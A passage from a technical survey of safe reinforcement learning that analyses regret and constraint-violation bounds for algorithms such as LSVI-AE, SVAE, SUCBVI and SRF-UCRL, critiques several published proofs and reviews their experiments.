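A more serious objection is that the early violations may be unacceptable. Roknilamouki and colleagues point out that a limit on every step is often meant to prevent catastrophes such as collisions. Wei and colleagues themselves give patient privacy as an example, and a leak of medical records can't be undone, however careful the learner becomes. Cumulative positive violation gives such early violations no extra weight. With five features and a million episodes, a total violation of Hd√K would allow the largest possible excess at every step of the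 first 5,000 episodes.

Aggressive exploration is reasonable in a simulator, or where constraint violations do little harm and can be reversed. In other settings, someone has to find a safe action before learning begins.

### The violation bound

The violation has two sources. The first is that the penalty may be too small to stop the learner from choosing an action known to be unsafe. Every state has a safe action, which with high probability incurs no penalty. Estimated values lie between 0 and H, so the learner chooses another action only if its penalty is at most H. In episode k, the optimistic excess of the chosen action is therefore at most about H/k. Summing over all steps and episodes gives a total of order H² log K.

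The second source is uncertainty about costs. The true cost may exceed the optimistic estimate by the full width of the confidence interval, and these widths make up the main term. Wei and colleagues state the totals, up to logarithms, as

Violation(K) = Õ( H√(dK) ) for linear costs

Violation(K) = Õ( Hγ_K√K ) for kernel costs

The bound for linear costs is too small by a factor of √d. The uncertainties √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) add up to order √(dK) at each step, but each interval also includes a factor β of order √d, as in LC-LUCB. The lemma's own proof therefore gives

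Violation(K) = Õ( Hd√K )

The kernel bound confirms this. For a linear kernel, γ_K is of order d log K, so Hγ_K√K becomes Hd√K. Zuo and colleagues report that their bound of H√(SAK) for finite problems with a safe action in every state matches LSVI-AE's. With d = SA, their bound matches the one stated for LSVI-AE but is smaller than the proven one by a factor of √(SA).

### The regret bound

The regret bound is

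Regret(K) = Õ( √(d³H⁴K) )

This is the rate of LSVI-UCB without a constraint. As with SUCBVI, the bound doesn't contain the safety slack.

The proof has a problem similar to the one Roknilamouki and colleagues found in the analysis of SLUCB-QVI. Suppose a state has two actions with estimated values 10 and 0, the second action is safe, and the penalty factor is 100. If the first action's optimistic cost exceeds the limit by slightly less than 0.1, the learner chooses it and the state's value is 10. If the excess is slightly more than 0.1, the learner chooses the second action and the value is 0. A tiny change in the cost estimate can therefore change the value function by 10. The covering argument assumes that the actions chosen under two similar estimates have similar features, but they may not.

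A small change to the algorithm seems to fix this for linear costs. The learner can subtract the penalty from the value it passes back:

V_h^k(s) = max_a { Q_h^k(s, a) − Z_h^k · (c̲_h^k(s, a) − τ)₊ }

In the example, an optimistic excess of x now gives a value equal to the larger of 10 − 100x and 0, which has no jumps. The covering lemma in the paper's appendix already describes value functions of this form, although the algorithm computes different ones. The estimates remain optimistic because the best safe action incurs no penalty. The penalty factor is at most K, so it affects the covering number only through a logarithm and doesn't change the rate. An infinite penalty, which would exclude every action known to be unsafe, would bring the jumps back.

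A full proof for kernel costs would also have to cover all the cost estimates the kernel allows. The published argument doesn't, so the regret rate is less certain in this case.

### How tight are the bounds?

Wei and colleagues also state lower bounds of order dH√(HK) for regret and √(HK) for violation. Dividing their stated upper bounds for linear costs by these gives

√(d³H⁴K) / (dH√(HK)) = √(dH)

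H√(dK) / √(HK) = √(dH)

Both gaps are about 7 for five features and ten steps. With the corrected violation bound of Hd√K, the second gap grows to d√H, or about 16. Wei and colleagues suggest closing the gaps by updating the policy rarely, a technique that He and colleagues used for linear MDPs without a constraint.

The lower bounds come from a chain of states with 2^(d−1) actions each. At every state in the chain, one action has a slightly higher chance than the others of reaching a rewarding final state. This action is also the only safe one. Its cost is 0, while the cost of every other action exceeds the limit by 1.

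The theorem requires d to be at least 4, and in that case these costs are not linear in the features. A learner can also find the safe action in each state by trying every action once and keeping the one with cost 0. With d = 4 and H = 10, there are eight actions and ten states in the chain, so this learner makes at most 70 unsafe choices, however long it runs. The proof's lower bound on the expected violation is about 0.12√K, which exceeds 70 after about 330,000 episodes, so the argument for the violation bound can't be right.

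The regret bound still holds, because the unconstrained lower bound applies here too. Replacing the leaves of the tree in Xiong and colleagues' first lower bound with actions recovers the violation rate. The learner faces the same d actions at every step, each with its own feature. One action is safe but gives no reward. The others give reward 1 and exceed the limit by a small Δ, except that one may have cost exactly τ. Their argument then gives a violation of order √(dHK) for any learner whose regret is well below the trivial bound. This is larger than √(HK) by a factor of √d, so the gap to the corrected upper bound is again √(dH).

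### The Frozen Lake experiment

Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on the 10-by-10 Frozen Lake grid that Amani and colleagues used, for 1,000 episodes of 15 steps each. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 6, and all other moves gave 0.01. Hitting a hazard had a cost of 1, a safe move had a cost of −1, and the cost limit was 0.

The paper compares LSVI-AE with LSVI, which ignores the constraint, and LSVI-Primal, which uses the ordinary multiplier. In the plotted curves, LSVI-AE reached about the same reward as LSVI at a much lower cost. LSVI-Primal learned little and improved on LSVI only in cost. A map of visits after 500 episodes shows LSVI-AE avoiding the unsafe actions and following the best route.

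The experiment supports using the penalty instead of an ordinary multiplier, but it doesn't test large state spaces or kernel costs. Each of the 400 state-action pairs had its own feature, so the algorithm couldn't use data from one pair to learn about another. If the cost depends on where a move ends, a move with a 50 percent chance of hitting a hazard counts as safe under the limit, because its mean cost is 0.

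The learner must also have used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem prescribes. With 400 features and a failure probability of 0.05, the prescribed β is about 91. At that value, the learner would need more than 8,000 visits to a hazardous action at the same step to establish that the action is unsafe, but the run had only 1,000 episodes. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the corrected violation bound becomes useful after 160,000 episodes and the regret bound after about 14 billion.

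### Later work with function approximation

In their review of related work, Zuo and colleagues list only two algorithms, SUCBVI and LSVI-AE, that bound positive per-step violation without a known safe policy. Of the two, only LSVI-AE handles infinitely many states.

Other recent papers combine function approximation with positive violation, but they measure violation per episode, so costs can still cancel between steps. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) updates its multiplier much as LSVI-AE does, by adding only positive estimated violations. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) bounds regret and violation for a learner facing an adversary. These bounds grow more slowly than the number of episodes only if a term for the difficulty of learning the model grows slowly enough. That term contains a confidence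 width raised to the power H, so long episodes could be a problem.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports tests on a simulated quadrotor and a building. On the quadrotor, averaged over ten runs, its method had much less violation than the baselines and a final regret of 57, compared with 94 for a primal-dual method and 88 for another baseline. The baselines had lower regret at first, while they were exceeding the budget.

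## Bounds that depend on the instance: SVAE

The regret bounds of SUCBVI and LSVI-AE depend on a problem's size but not its difficulty. For example, good routes are much easier to identify in a warehouse where every safe route takes a predictable time than in one of equal size where routes jam at random, but each algorithm has the same bound for both warehouses. SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, has a regret bound that adapts to how much the rewards of safe policies vary and how hard it is to recognize unsafe actions.

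The state and action sets are finite. The learner knows the limit τ but not the rewards, costs or transitions, and the mean cost may depend on the step, the state and the action. As with SUCBVI, some policy must be safe from the first state, but the learner doesn't know which one and may break the limit while learning.

### How a constraint can simplify reward learning

An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. The worst-case regret rate of √(SAH³K) reflects a variance of this order. When total reward varies less, the learner needs fewer trials to tell a good policy from a bad one. *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and Du, 2023) uses this fact for problems without a safety constraint. The regret bound of its algorithm, MVP-V, shrinks with the variance and is nearly constant in K when the problem is deterministic.

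With a safety constraint, only the variance of safe policies should matter, and the constraint may exclude those with high variance. Zuo and colleagues show this with a chain of two-step choices. At each choice, the learner can move to state A for certain or take a gamble that leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each. State A gives a reward of 1. In state B, one action gives 1 and another gives 0.

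- If both actions in B exceed the limit, B is a dead-end state and the gamble is unsafe. The only safe choice is the certain move, so the reward is always 1 and its variance is 0.
- If the certain move and the better action in B exceed the limit instead, a safe policy has to gamble and accept 0 in state B. The reward is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its variance is 1/4.

The two cases differ only in their costs. If b of the n choices in a chain are of the second type, the variance of the total reward is b/4.

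The first measure of variance is the largest among safe policies:

Var* = max over safe policies π of the variance of an episode's total reward under π

A constraint can lower this maximum but never raise it, since it only removes policies. Var* includes both noise in the observed rewards and randomness in the transitions, and it can overstate how hard an instance is. In the chain, every version has only one safe policy, so once the learner knows which actions are safe, it has nothing left to learn about reward, yet Var* can be as large as n/4.

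The second measure, V_Σ, follows what happens during learning. Let u_k be the step of the first unsafe action in episode k, or H + 1 if there is none. Then

V_Σ = Σ_{k=1}^{K} Σ_{h<u_k} [ variance of the reward at (s_h^k, a_h^k) + variance of V⋆_{h+1}(s') over next states s' ]

where V⋆ is the value of the best safe policy. V_Σ can be far below K·Var*, because the learner may soon settle on a policy with little randomness. In one of the experiments, the best safe action always returned 0.5 and another safe action returned 0.1 or 0.7 with equal probability. Var* was 0.09, so K·Var* was 900 after 10,000 episodes. V_Σ averaged only 2.7, since the learner chose the random action about 30 times. In the other direction, the regret proof shows that V_Σ is at most a constant multiple of K·Var*, plus terms that the rest of the regret bound absorbs.

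The shape of the safe subgraph limits how much variance the transitions can create. Count the random transitions on each path through the subgraph, and call the largest count the *branching depth*. For a given safe policy, let the *span* be the largest difference in expected later reward between two possible successors of the same action. A quantity confined to an interval of length w has variance at most w²/4, so the transitions contribute at most

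(span)² · (branching depth) / 4

to the variance of that policy's total reward. The chain attains this bound exactly, with a span of 1 and a branching depth of b. If all possible successors are equally good, the span is 0 and random transitions add no variance at all.

### The separate cost of finding out what is unsafe

A problem with no variance among safe policies can still contain a rare trap that takes the learner a long time to discover. Zuo and colleagues measure this difficulty by a second recursion over the steps of the episode. For an unsafe action a in state s at step h, let

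κ_h(s, a) = 1 / (c_h(s, a) − τ)² if c_h(s, a) > τ

κ_h(s, a) = min over dead-end successors s' of κ_{h+1}(s') / P_h(s' | s, a) otherwise

κ_h(s) = Σ κ_h(s, a) over the unsafe actions a in s

The first line is the usual number of trials needed to tell a mean cost from the limit, up to constants and logarithms. The second line applies to actions that are harmless in themselves but may lead to a dead end. It takes a minimum over dead-end successors because one is enough to rule out the action. The sum is over the actions at that successor, since the learner must rule out all of them to recognize the dead end. The sum is divided by the transition probability because the learner can try those actions only when the transition occurs.

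The *identification complexity* C is the sum of κ_h(s) over all states and steps that a safe policy can reach. The sum excludes other states because the first unsafe action of an episode always happens in a state that the learner reached safely.

In the two-step trap example, both actions in the trap cost 1 and the limit is 0.5, so each contributes 1/0.5² = 4. Action b reaches the trap with probability 0.01, which makes κ for b equal to (4 + 4)/0.01 = 800. No other unsafe action is available in a state that a safe policy can reach, so C is also 800.

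For a simple class of problems, Zuo and colleagues prove that κ is the right measure of this difficulty. Any rule that permanently rules out an unsafe action, with a small probability δ of wrongly ruling it out if it is safe, needs on average at least

(κ/32) · ln(1/(2δ))

trials of that action. The proof assumes that different branches of the problem never share a state.

When branches do share states, κ can be far too large. Suppose an action that seems harmless leads into a corridor of four states, each with five actions that all lead to the next state. The corridor ends in a state where all five actions exceed the limit by 0.5, which contributes 5 · 4 = 20. Each corridor state multiplies this by five because the recursion counts the same evidence again for every action, so κ for the first action is 20 · 5⁴ = 12,500. But the learner has to recognize the last state as a dead end only once.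 After that, a single trial of each corridor action shows where it leads.

### The algorithm

Like SUCBVI, SVAE is optimistic about safety, but it estimates a separate cost for each step, state and action and uses a sharper bonus for reward. Let n be the number of past trials of action a in state s at step h, or 1 if there have been none, and let ℓ = ln(32S²AHK/δ). Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from step H and does the following at each step.

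1. It computes an optimistic cost for each state and action: c̲_h(s, a) = ĉ_h(s, a) − √(2ℓ/n), where ĉ is the average observed cost.
2. It keeps an action as a candidate if c̲_h(s, a) ≤ τ and every successor observed so far has a candidate action at the next step.
3. It adds to each action's estimated value the bonus

b_h(s, a) = 4√(v̂_P · ℓ/n) + 2√(v̂_R · ℓ/n) + (16(H − h) + 5) · ℓ/n

Here v̂_P is the variance of the estimated next-state value under the observed transition frequencies, and v̂_R is the variance of the observed rewards.

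4. In each state it chooses the candidate with the largest estimated value. If a state has no candidates, it chooses among all actions.

With high probability, the candidates include every truly safe action, by the same induction as for SUCBVI. Optimism about reward needs more care because the bonus contains the variance of estimated values. Raising the estimate for a poor successor can bring it closer to the others, which lowers the variance and therefore the bonus. The total could then fall even though the successor's value rose. The last term of the bonus is large enough that the optimism argument still holds.

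One backward pass takes on the order of S²AH operations, as many as finding the safe subgraph of a known model.

The trap example shows how much longer the learner uses b when each action can have its own mean cost. With 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, ℓ is about 21.6. If the observed costs are exact, the learner needs 173 trials of each action in the trap, or 346 visits, before it stops using b. At one visit per hundred uses of b, that takes about 34,600 episodes and adds 173 to the cumulative positive violation. SUCBVI needed 125 visits and about 12,500 episodes because it pools the observations from both actions, on the assumption that they have the same cost.

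### Rare costs and zero observed variance

The bonus for reward adapts to the observed variance, but the width of the interval for cost doesn't depend on how much the observed costs vary. Zuo and colleagues justify this asymmetry by showing that a rare high cost can go unobserved. Let τ = 0.5, and suppose an action costs 1 with probability 0.039 and 0.49 otherwise. Its mean cost is 0.51, so it is unsafe. After 50 trials, there is a 14 percent chance that every observed cost was 0.49. The observed variance is then 0, and a learner whose interval shrank to zero with the variance would declare the action safe.

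SVAE, however, only rules actions out and never declares one safe, so the relevant danger is that it removes a safe action. For example, an action whose cost is usually 0.51 but is 0 with probability 0.039 has a mean cost of 0.49 and is safe. A learner that treated an observed variance of 0 as the true variance could remove this action permanently. The paper proves that in both cases a valid interval must keep a width of order 1/n even when the observed variance is 0.

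This doesn't rule out a variance-adaptive interval for costs. The reward bonus already has a term of order 1/n for this purpose, and the same kind of interval would be valid for costs and could prevent many violations. For example, SVAE needs 20,000ℓ trials to rule out an action that always costs 0.51, but it would need about 500ℓ with an interval like the one in the analysis of the rewards, 2√(v̂ℓ/n) + 5ℓ/n.

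### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of SVAE is

Regret(K) = Õ( √(SAH · min{V_Σ, K·Var*}) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH² )

The proof splits each episode at its first unsafe action. Up to that point, the learner behaves exactly like the safe policy that replaces each of the learner's unsafe actions with the best safe action. The variance of that policy's total reward is at most Var*. Summing the bonuses as for UCBVI, with Var* in place of H², gives the first term.

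The second term covers the steps from the first unsafe action onwards. Each time the learner uses an unsafe candidate, it has some chance of collecting evidence against it (0.01 for b in the trap example). Since a limited amount of evidence is enough to rule the action out, the number of episodes with an unsafe action is at most of order min{K, C}, up to a logarithm. The variance in each of these episodes can be as large as H². The proof also has to cover every value function the algorithm could produce, because the best safe policy is no longer a valid benchmark once the learner has left the safe subgraph. Covering all these functions adds a further factor of √S, which is why S is outside the root, and it avoids the false inequality in the analysis of SUCBVI.

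If Var* = 0, the first term vanishes. C doesn't depend on K, so the rest of the bound grows only through logarithms, and the regret is polylogarithmic in K. The trap example is such a problem, because every safe policy earns exactly 0. With S = 3, A = 2 and H = 2, the second term is 3√(16 · 800) ≈ 339 and the third is 72. Before constants and logarithms, the bound is therefore about 411 however long the run. (As with SUCBVI, the actual regret is negative while the learner keeps choosing b.)

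This result requires that the rewards of safe actions have no noise and that C be small compared with K. Any noise in those rewards makes Var* positive, which brings back the √K term. If the trap had a probability of one in a million, C would be 8 million, and the bound would grow like √K for the first 8 million episodes.

A larger example shows which term matters most. Take 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, and ignore constants and logarithms.

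| | Variance term | Identification term | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Var* = 25 (the maximum), C ≥ K | 112,000 | 707,000 | 50,000 |
| Var* = 0.25, C ≥ K | 11,000 | 707,000 | 50,000 |
| Var* = 0.25, C = 10,000 | 11,000 | 71,000 | 50,000 |

Low variance alone hardly improves the bound if unsafe actions are hard to recognize. Even with C = 10,000, identification accounts for more than half of the total.

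In the worst case, the identification term dominates and SVAE's regret is Õ(S√(AH³K)), the same leading rate as OMDPD. SUCBVI's theorem gives a rate smaller by a factor of √S, √(SAH³K), but it assumes that costs depend only on the state, and its published proof does not establish that rate. Without the false inequality, the proof gives S√(AH⁴K), which is larger than SVAE's rate by a factor of √H. If C is bounded and K is large enough, SVAE's leading term is at most √(SAH³K), which matches the lower bound for problems without a constraint.

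### The violation bounds

The cumulative positive violation of SVAE is, with high probability,

Viol(K) = Õ( H√(SAK) + S²AH² )

and if every action above the limit exceeds it by at least the cost gap Δ_c,

Viol(K) = Õ( SAH/Δ_c + S²AH² )

The argument is the same as for SUCBVI, but the first term is √(AH) times SUCBVI's √(SHK), because the learner must estimate HSA mean costs instead of S. If costs depend only on the state, pooling the observations recovers SUCBVI's bounds.

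Zuo and colleagues also give the constants. The general bound is

4√2 · H√(SAKℓ) + S²AH(H − 1)/2

In the example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and with δ = 0.05, the bound on total violation falls below the trivial bound of HK after about 46,000 episodes. After a million episodes it is about 2.2 million, or about 0.2 per step.

C doesn't appear in either violation bound. As with SUCBVI, a rarer trap doesn't raise the total violation.

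### How much of the regret is unavoidable

Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound for horizons of at least 64 steps. Choose a variance v of at most H/128 and a complexity Γ between 16(A − 1) and SAH/64, with K and Γ both at least 16SA/H and K at least SA. For every algorithm there is then a problem with Var* between 3v/4 and v, and C of order Γ, on which its expected regret is of order at least

√(SAHKv) + √(SAH · min{K, Γ})

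The first part matches the variance term of the upper bound up to logarithms. Its proof uses about H/16 separate gambles in each episode, with a hidden best action that wins slightly more often. Each gamble decides the reward of a single step, so its variance is at most 1/4 and their total is only about H/64. The theorem therefore covers variances only up to H/128, although Var* can be as large as H²/4. At variances of order H², the lower bound of √(SAH³K) for unconstrained problems applies. The theorem leaves the range in between open.

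The second part of the lower bound comes from problems in which each of many states has one safe action, unknown to the learner. Every wrong choice breaks the safety limit and loses some reward later in the episode. SVAE's identification term is larger than this lower bound by a factor of H√S.

The same construction gives a stronger bound if the loss per wrong choice is larger. The paper sets this loss to √(SAH/min{K, Γ}), up to a constant, but rewards between 0 and 1 allow a loss of up to about H/8. With that value, the argument gives regret of order H · min{K, Γ}. When Γ is at the top of its range and K ≥ Γ, the gap in the identification term shrinks from H√S to √S.

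The larger weakness is the range of C. For C up to SAH/64, the identification term in the upper bound is always smaller than the constant term S²AH², so the theorem can't show that regret must keep growing with C beyond that point. C is often larger than this. In the trap example, SAH is 12 and C is 800. The lower bound on trials needed to rule out an action covers large values of C, but a learner can have low regret without ruling out every unsafe action.

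### The experiments

All experiments were synthetic, with 10,000 episodes and a limit of 0.6. The largest was a 5-by-5 grid with 20 steps per episode, where the learner crossed from left to right and then stayed at a goal with a mean reward of 0.9 per step. Other squares gave 0.1. Moves sometimes slipped sideways, and the direct route through the middle exceeded the limit. The baselines were SUCBVI, MVP-V, and MVP-V restricted to SVAE's candidate actions. The results below are averages over eight random grids with five runs each. The second column counts only episodes in which the policy was worse than the best safe one, so unsafe episodes with high reward can't offset bad ones.

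| Algorithm | Regret | Regret, positive part only | Cumulative positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAE | −2,406 | 1,428 | 1,426 |
| SUCBVI | 150 | 2,590 | 1,546 |
| MVP-V with candidates | 45,989 | 46,756 | 3,005 |
| MVP-V | 31,238 | 34,020 | 2,816 |

SVAE's positive regret was 45 percent lower than SUCBVI's, though the difference varied widely between grids, and its violation was 8 percent lower. SVAE's total regret was negative because it earned extra reward from unsafe actions. In the last 500 episodes, its average value of 10.55 was still slightly above the best safe policy's 10.48, and its expected violation was 0.047 per episode. MVP-V may have performed poorly partly because its implementation updated the model only when a visit count had doubled.

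In this test, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theorem's reward bonus for SVAE by 0.0003 and the width of its cost intervals by 0.3, values they had tuned on separate grids. With the theorem's bonus, an action at the first step would keep the maximum possible value of 20 until the learner had tried it about 400 times. The regret bound is also uninformative at this size, because its constant term alone is 1,000,000, which exceeds the trivial bound of 200,000.

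One of three smaller experiments that isolate parts of the theory compared SVAE with versions that ignore the observed variance, on problems with Var* of 0, 0.0225 and 0.09. Using the variance of next-state values reduced total regret over 10,000 episodes by 0.11 to 0.12, equivalent to about one wrong choice. The reduction was no larger at Var* = 0 than at 0.09, so the experiment gives little evidence that low variance speeds up learning.

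The test of identification complexity is more convincing. A two-step problem offered a safe action and an unsafe one that had a higher reward but led to a dead end with probability p. As p fell from 0.4 to 0.05, C rose from 125 to 1,000, and the learner's average number of unsafe choices rose from 117 to 932. Visits to the dead end stayed at 46.5 and the total violation at 9.3. Reducing the cost gap from 0.3 to 0.1, with p fixed at 0.2, raised C from 111 to 1,000 and the unsafe choices from 127 to 1,057. The number of unsafe choices therefore follows C closely. These choices did not increase regret here, because the unsafe action had a higher reward than the safe one.

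The last experiment tested the backward recursion. One branch of a five-step problem gave more reward but led three steps later to a state where both actions were unsafe. Once the data had shown this, SVAE never entered the branch again. A version that checked only each action's own cost entered it another 9,910 times on average, and its total violation was 1,994, compared with 12 for SVAE. When one action at the end of the branch was safe, SVAE correctly continued to allow the branch.

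### A related effect in linear control

A constraint can also speed up learning by making the data more informative. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system whose next position is ax + bu plus noise, where x is the current position, u is the control, and a and b are unknown. The expected next position must stay within fixed bounds at every step, and the learner starts with a controller that it knows is safe. If the control is always −Fx for some constant F, the learner can estimate only a − bF, not a and b separately. Near a bound, a safe controller has to depart from this rule, which lets the learner separate a from b. With enough noise this happens often, and regret is Õ(√T) instead of the Õ(T^(2/3)) that the paper proves for general noise. In the second part of the work, Schiffer and Janson (2025)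 achieve Õ(√T) regret for all light-tailed noise distributions, against linear controllers that switch to a safe control at the bounds. The error in a and b falls like 1/√t after t steps when the constraint binds often, and when it rarely binds, the problem is close to an unconstrained one, for which √T was already achievable. Both papers treat a single position and a single control. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) also proves Õ(√T) regret for linear control, under constraints that must hold with a set probability at every time step.

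## How many episodes it takes to find a safe, near-optimal policy

Regret counts the reward lost in every episode, but an engineer who trains a robot in a test hall and deploys it later may care only about the final policy. In the safe problem, sample complexity is the number of episodes until the learner can output a policy π̂ that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

V_1⋆(s_1) − V_1^π̂(s_1) ≤ ε

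where V⋆ is the value of the best safe policy. This condition alone would let the learner output an unsafe policy with a high reward. Xiong and colleagues therefore also require π̂ to be *ε-safe*, which means that its expected total excess over the limit in one episode is at most ε:

E[ Σ_h (c(s_h) − τ)₊ ] ≤ ε

Without further assumptions, a learner cannot guarantee an excess of exactly 0, because a very rare trap may never appear in the data. But an ε-safe policy may also take known risks. In the two-step trap example, always playing b has an expected excess of 0.005 and earns more than any safe policy, so it counts as both ε-safe and near-optimal at ε = 0.01. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least the cost gap Δ_c, an ε-safe policy enters unsafe states in at most a fraction ε/Δ_c of episodes.

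### From regret to sample complexity

A learner with low regret can output a mixture of the K policies it has played. In each new episode, the mixture follows one of these policies, drawn uniformly at random at the start, for the whole episode. Its value is the average of their values, so it falls short of V⋆ by Regret(K)/K. Its expected excess is at most of order Viol(K)/K, plus a term that shrinks like 1/K.

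For SUCBVI, the regret rate that survives without the false inequality is S√(AH⁴K). Dividing by K and setting the result to ε gives

K = S²AH⁴/ε²

The violation bound, √(SHK) + S²AH², falls to an average of ε per episode sooner, after about SH/ε² + S²AH²/ε episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and ε = 1, a tenth of the maximum reward per episode, the safety guarantee takes about 50,000 episodes and the reward guarantee about 5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

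The mixture is ε-safe but not free of violation, because it includes policies from before the learner had identified what was dangerous. In the trap example, SUCBVI played b in about 12,500 of 100,000 episodes, so the mixture plays b one time in eight and enters the trap about once in 800 episodes. The learner's latest policy plays a and is safe, but a bound on total violation doesn't guarantee that any particular policy is safe. If the run had stopped after 10,000 episodes, the latest policy would probably still have played b.

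Picking one past policy and keeping it is also risky, because the average regret can be 0 even when half of the policies are poor. This happens if the poor half earn 1 less than the best safe policy and the other half earn 1 more by breaking the limit.

Neither problem arises for the zero-violation algorithms. With high probability all K policies are safe, so the mixture is too. None has a value above V⋆, so at least half fall short of it by no more than twice the average shortfall. The learner can therefore safely draw five at random, run each for a while and keep the best. The drawback is that the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the slack factor κ. For SLUCB-QVI, solving κ√(d³H⁴K) = εK gives K = κ²d³H⁴/ε², which is about 2.1 billion episodes for five features, ten steps, a slack of 0.5 and ε = 1.

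### Exploring without a reward: SRF-UCRL

Xiong and colleagues' second algorithm, SRF-UCRL, is for reward-free exploration, in which the learner collects data before it receives a reward function and must then produce a good policy for whichever one it is given. This is useful when rewards are too rare to give much guidance, or when one robot will have several tasks. The costs stay the same throughout, and the learner observes them as in SUCBVI. Huang and colleagues studied safe reward-free exploration in 2022, but they constrained whole episodes, assumed a known safe baseline policy and let the learner observe true costs.

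SRF-UCRL keeps SUCBVI's optimistic safe subgraph and replaces the value estimate with an estimate of its own ignorance. For a candidate action a in state s, let n be the number of past visits to (s, a) at step h. The *uncertainty function* is

W_h(s, a) = min{ H, M(n) + Σ_{s'} P̂_h(s' | s, a) · max_b W_{h+1}(s', b) }

M(n) = 2H√(2Λ/n) + SHΛ/n

The maximum is over the candidate actions in s', and Λ is of order log(1/δ) + S, up to other logarithmic factors. In each state the learner plays the candidate with the largest W, so it moves toward the parts of the safe subgraph where its estimates are least certain. In a dead-end state it chooses among all actions, as SUCBVI does.

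The first term of M accounts for errors in the transition probabilities. No reward function can give a future value above H, so an error of a given size in P̂ can distort the value of any policy by at most H times that size. One function W therefore bounds the error for every reward function, and the learner doesn't need to know the reward function in advance.

The second term covers successors that the learner has not yet seen. A successor with probability p remains unseen after n trials of the action with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). So, with high probability, every unseen successor has a probability below about Λ/n. There are at most S of them, so the next trial reaches one with probability at most SΛ/n, and reaching one can increase the violation by as much as H.

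Exploration stops when W at the start of the episode is at most ε/2. The loop condition in the published pseudocode reverses this inequality, but the text and the proof use the rule as stated here. The learner then stores its estimated transitions, successor sets and unsafe states. When given a reward function, it runs dynamic programming on the estimated safe subgraph.

The estimated subgraph contains the true one, so the best safe policy π⋆ is among the policies the learner compares. The learner underestimates the value of π⋆ by at most ε/2 and overestimates the value of the policy it chooses by at most ε/2. Since the chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high as that of π⋆, the chosen policy is ε-optimal. The same threshold limits the violation. As long as no surprise occurs, the policy visits only states that the learner has not ruled out, and their total expected excess is at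 most W. Surprises add at most another W, so the total is at most 2W ≤ ε.

Unlike the conversion from regret, this rule lets the learner detect when it has finished, so on an easy problem it may stop after far fewer episodes than the worst-case bound.

That bound comes from adding up M. In each episode before the last, W is above ε/2, and W is at most of the order of the M values the learner expects to collect along its path. For one triple of step, state and action, the first term of M sums to order H√(ΛN) over N visits, and the second to SHΛ, up to a logarithm. Over all HSA triples and HK visits, this gives

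εK ≲ H²√(SAKΛ) + S²AH²Λ

and solving for K gives

K = Õ( (S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S) )

The S²AH²/ε term is the price of a safe output policy. It comes entirely from hidden successors, and the corresponding bound for RF-UCRL, the unconstrained algorithm on which Xiong and colleagues built theirs, lacks it. Dividing it by the other term gives Sε/H², so it is the larger of the two only when

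ε > H²/S

No policy can fall short of the optimum by more than H, so the safety term can dominate only if there are more states than steps. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the threshold is 10, which is the maximum reward, so the safety term never dominates. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the safety term is 50,000 and the other term is 500,000. Multiplying their sum by log(1/δ) + S ≈ 13 gives about 7 million episodes. With 1,000 states, the threshold falls to 0.1, and at ε = 1 the safety term is ten times the other. Much of the safety term's size comes from allowing for the worst case. A learner that knew each move had at most four possible outcomes could replace S with 4 in the second term of M, and the safety term would then never dominate for horizons above four.

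Xiong and colleagues argue that for small ε and δ the leading term is H⁴SA·log(1/δ)/ε², so safety requires no extra episodes. They are right about the safety term when ε is small, but dropping the S in the last factor requires log(1/δ) to exceed S. With 100 states, δ would have to be below 10⁻⁴³. At any ordinary δ, the leading term is S²AH⁴/ε², the same as for the mixture of SUCBVI's policies. SRF-UCRL's advantage is that its data can be used for every reward function. Xiong and colleagues expect variance-based intervals to remove a factor of H.

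The learner still breaks the limit while it explores. The theorem bounds the cumulative violation during exploration by Õ(√(ST) + S²AH²), as for SUCBVI, rather than by ε, as stated in the paper's introduction. In the small example, this bound is about 77,000 over 7 million episodes, or roughly 0.01 per episode. In the experiment, the expected violation of SRF-UCRL's output policy converged to zero and its reward converged to that of the best safe policy, while RF-UCRL's output policy continued to violate the limit.

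### Exploring outward from known safe states

An older line of work allows no violations during exploration but requires stronger assumptions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover on unknown terrain. Its transitions are known and deterministic, but only the small set of states where it starts is known to be safe. The rover is never reset, so there are no episodes.

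Their algorithm, SafeMDP, relies on the cost being smooth. Costs in two states at distance D can differ by at most L·D, for a known constant L. The learner also models the cost as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives each state an estimate and a standard deviation based on measurements nearby. If u(s') is the upper end of the interval at a certified state s', then every state s with

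u(s') + L·distance(s, s') ≤ τ

meets the limit as well. With τ = 0.5 and L = 0.1 per metre, a state whose cost is at most 0.3 vouches for everything within two metres. Once further measurements lower the upper end to 0.2, the radius grows to three.

To be certified, a state must meet the limit, and the rover must be able to reach it from the certified set and return through states that also meet the limit. A crater with a safe floor can't be certified if its walls are too steep to climb. The episodic algorithms don't require a way back because the reset returns the learner, so the safe subgraph only has to keep it safe until step H.

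The requirement to return comes from Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which shows that finding the best exploration policy that is guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard when the dynamics are uncertain. Their method searches only a subset of the safe policies, and according to Turchetta and colleagues it must solve a large linear program at every step. When moves are deterministic and known, checking for a way back is an ordinary graph search.

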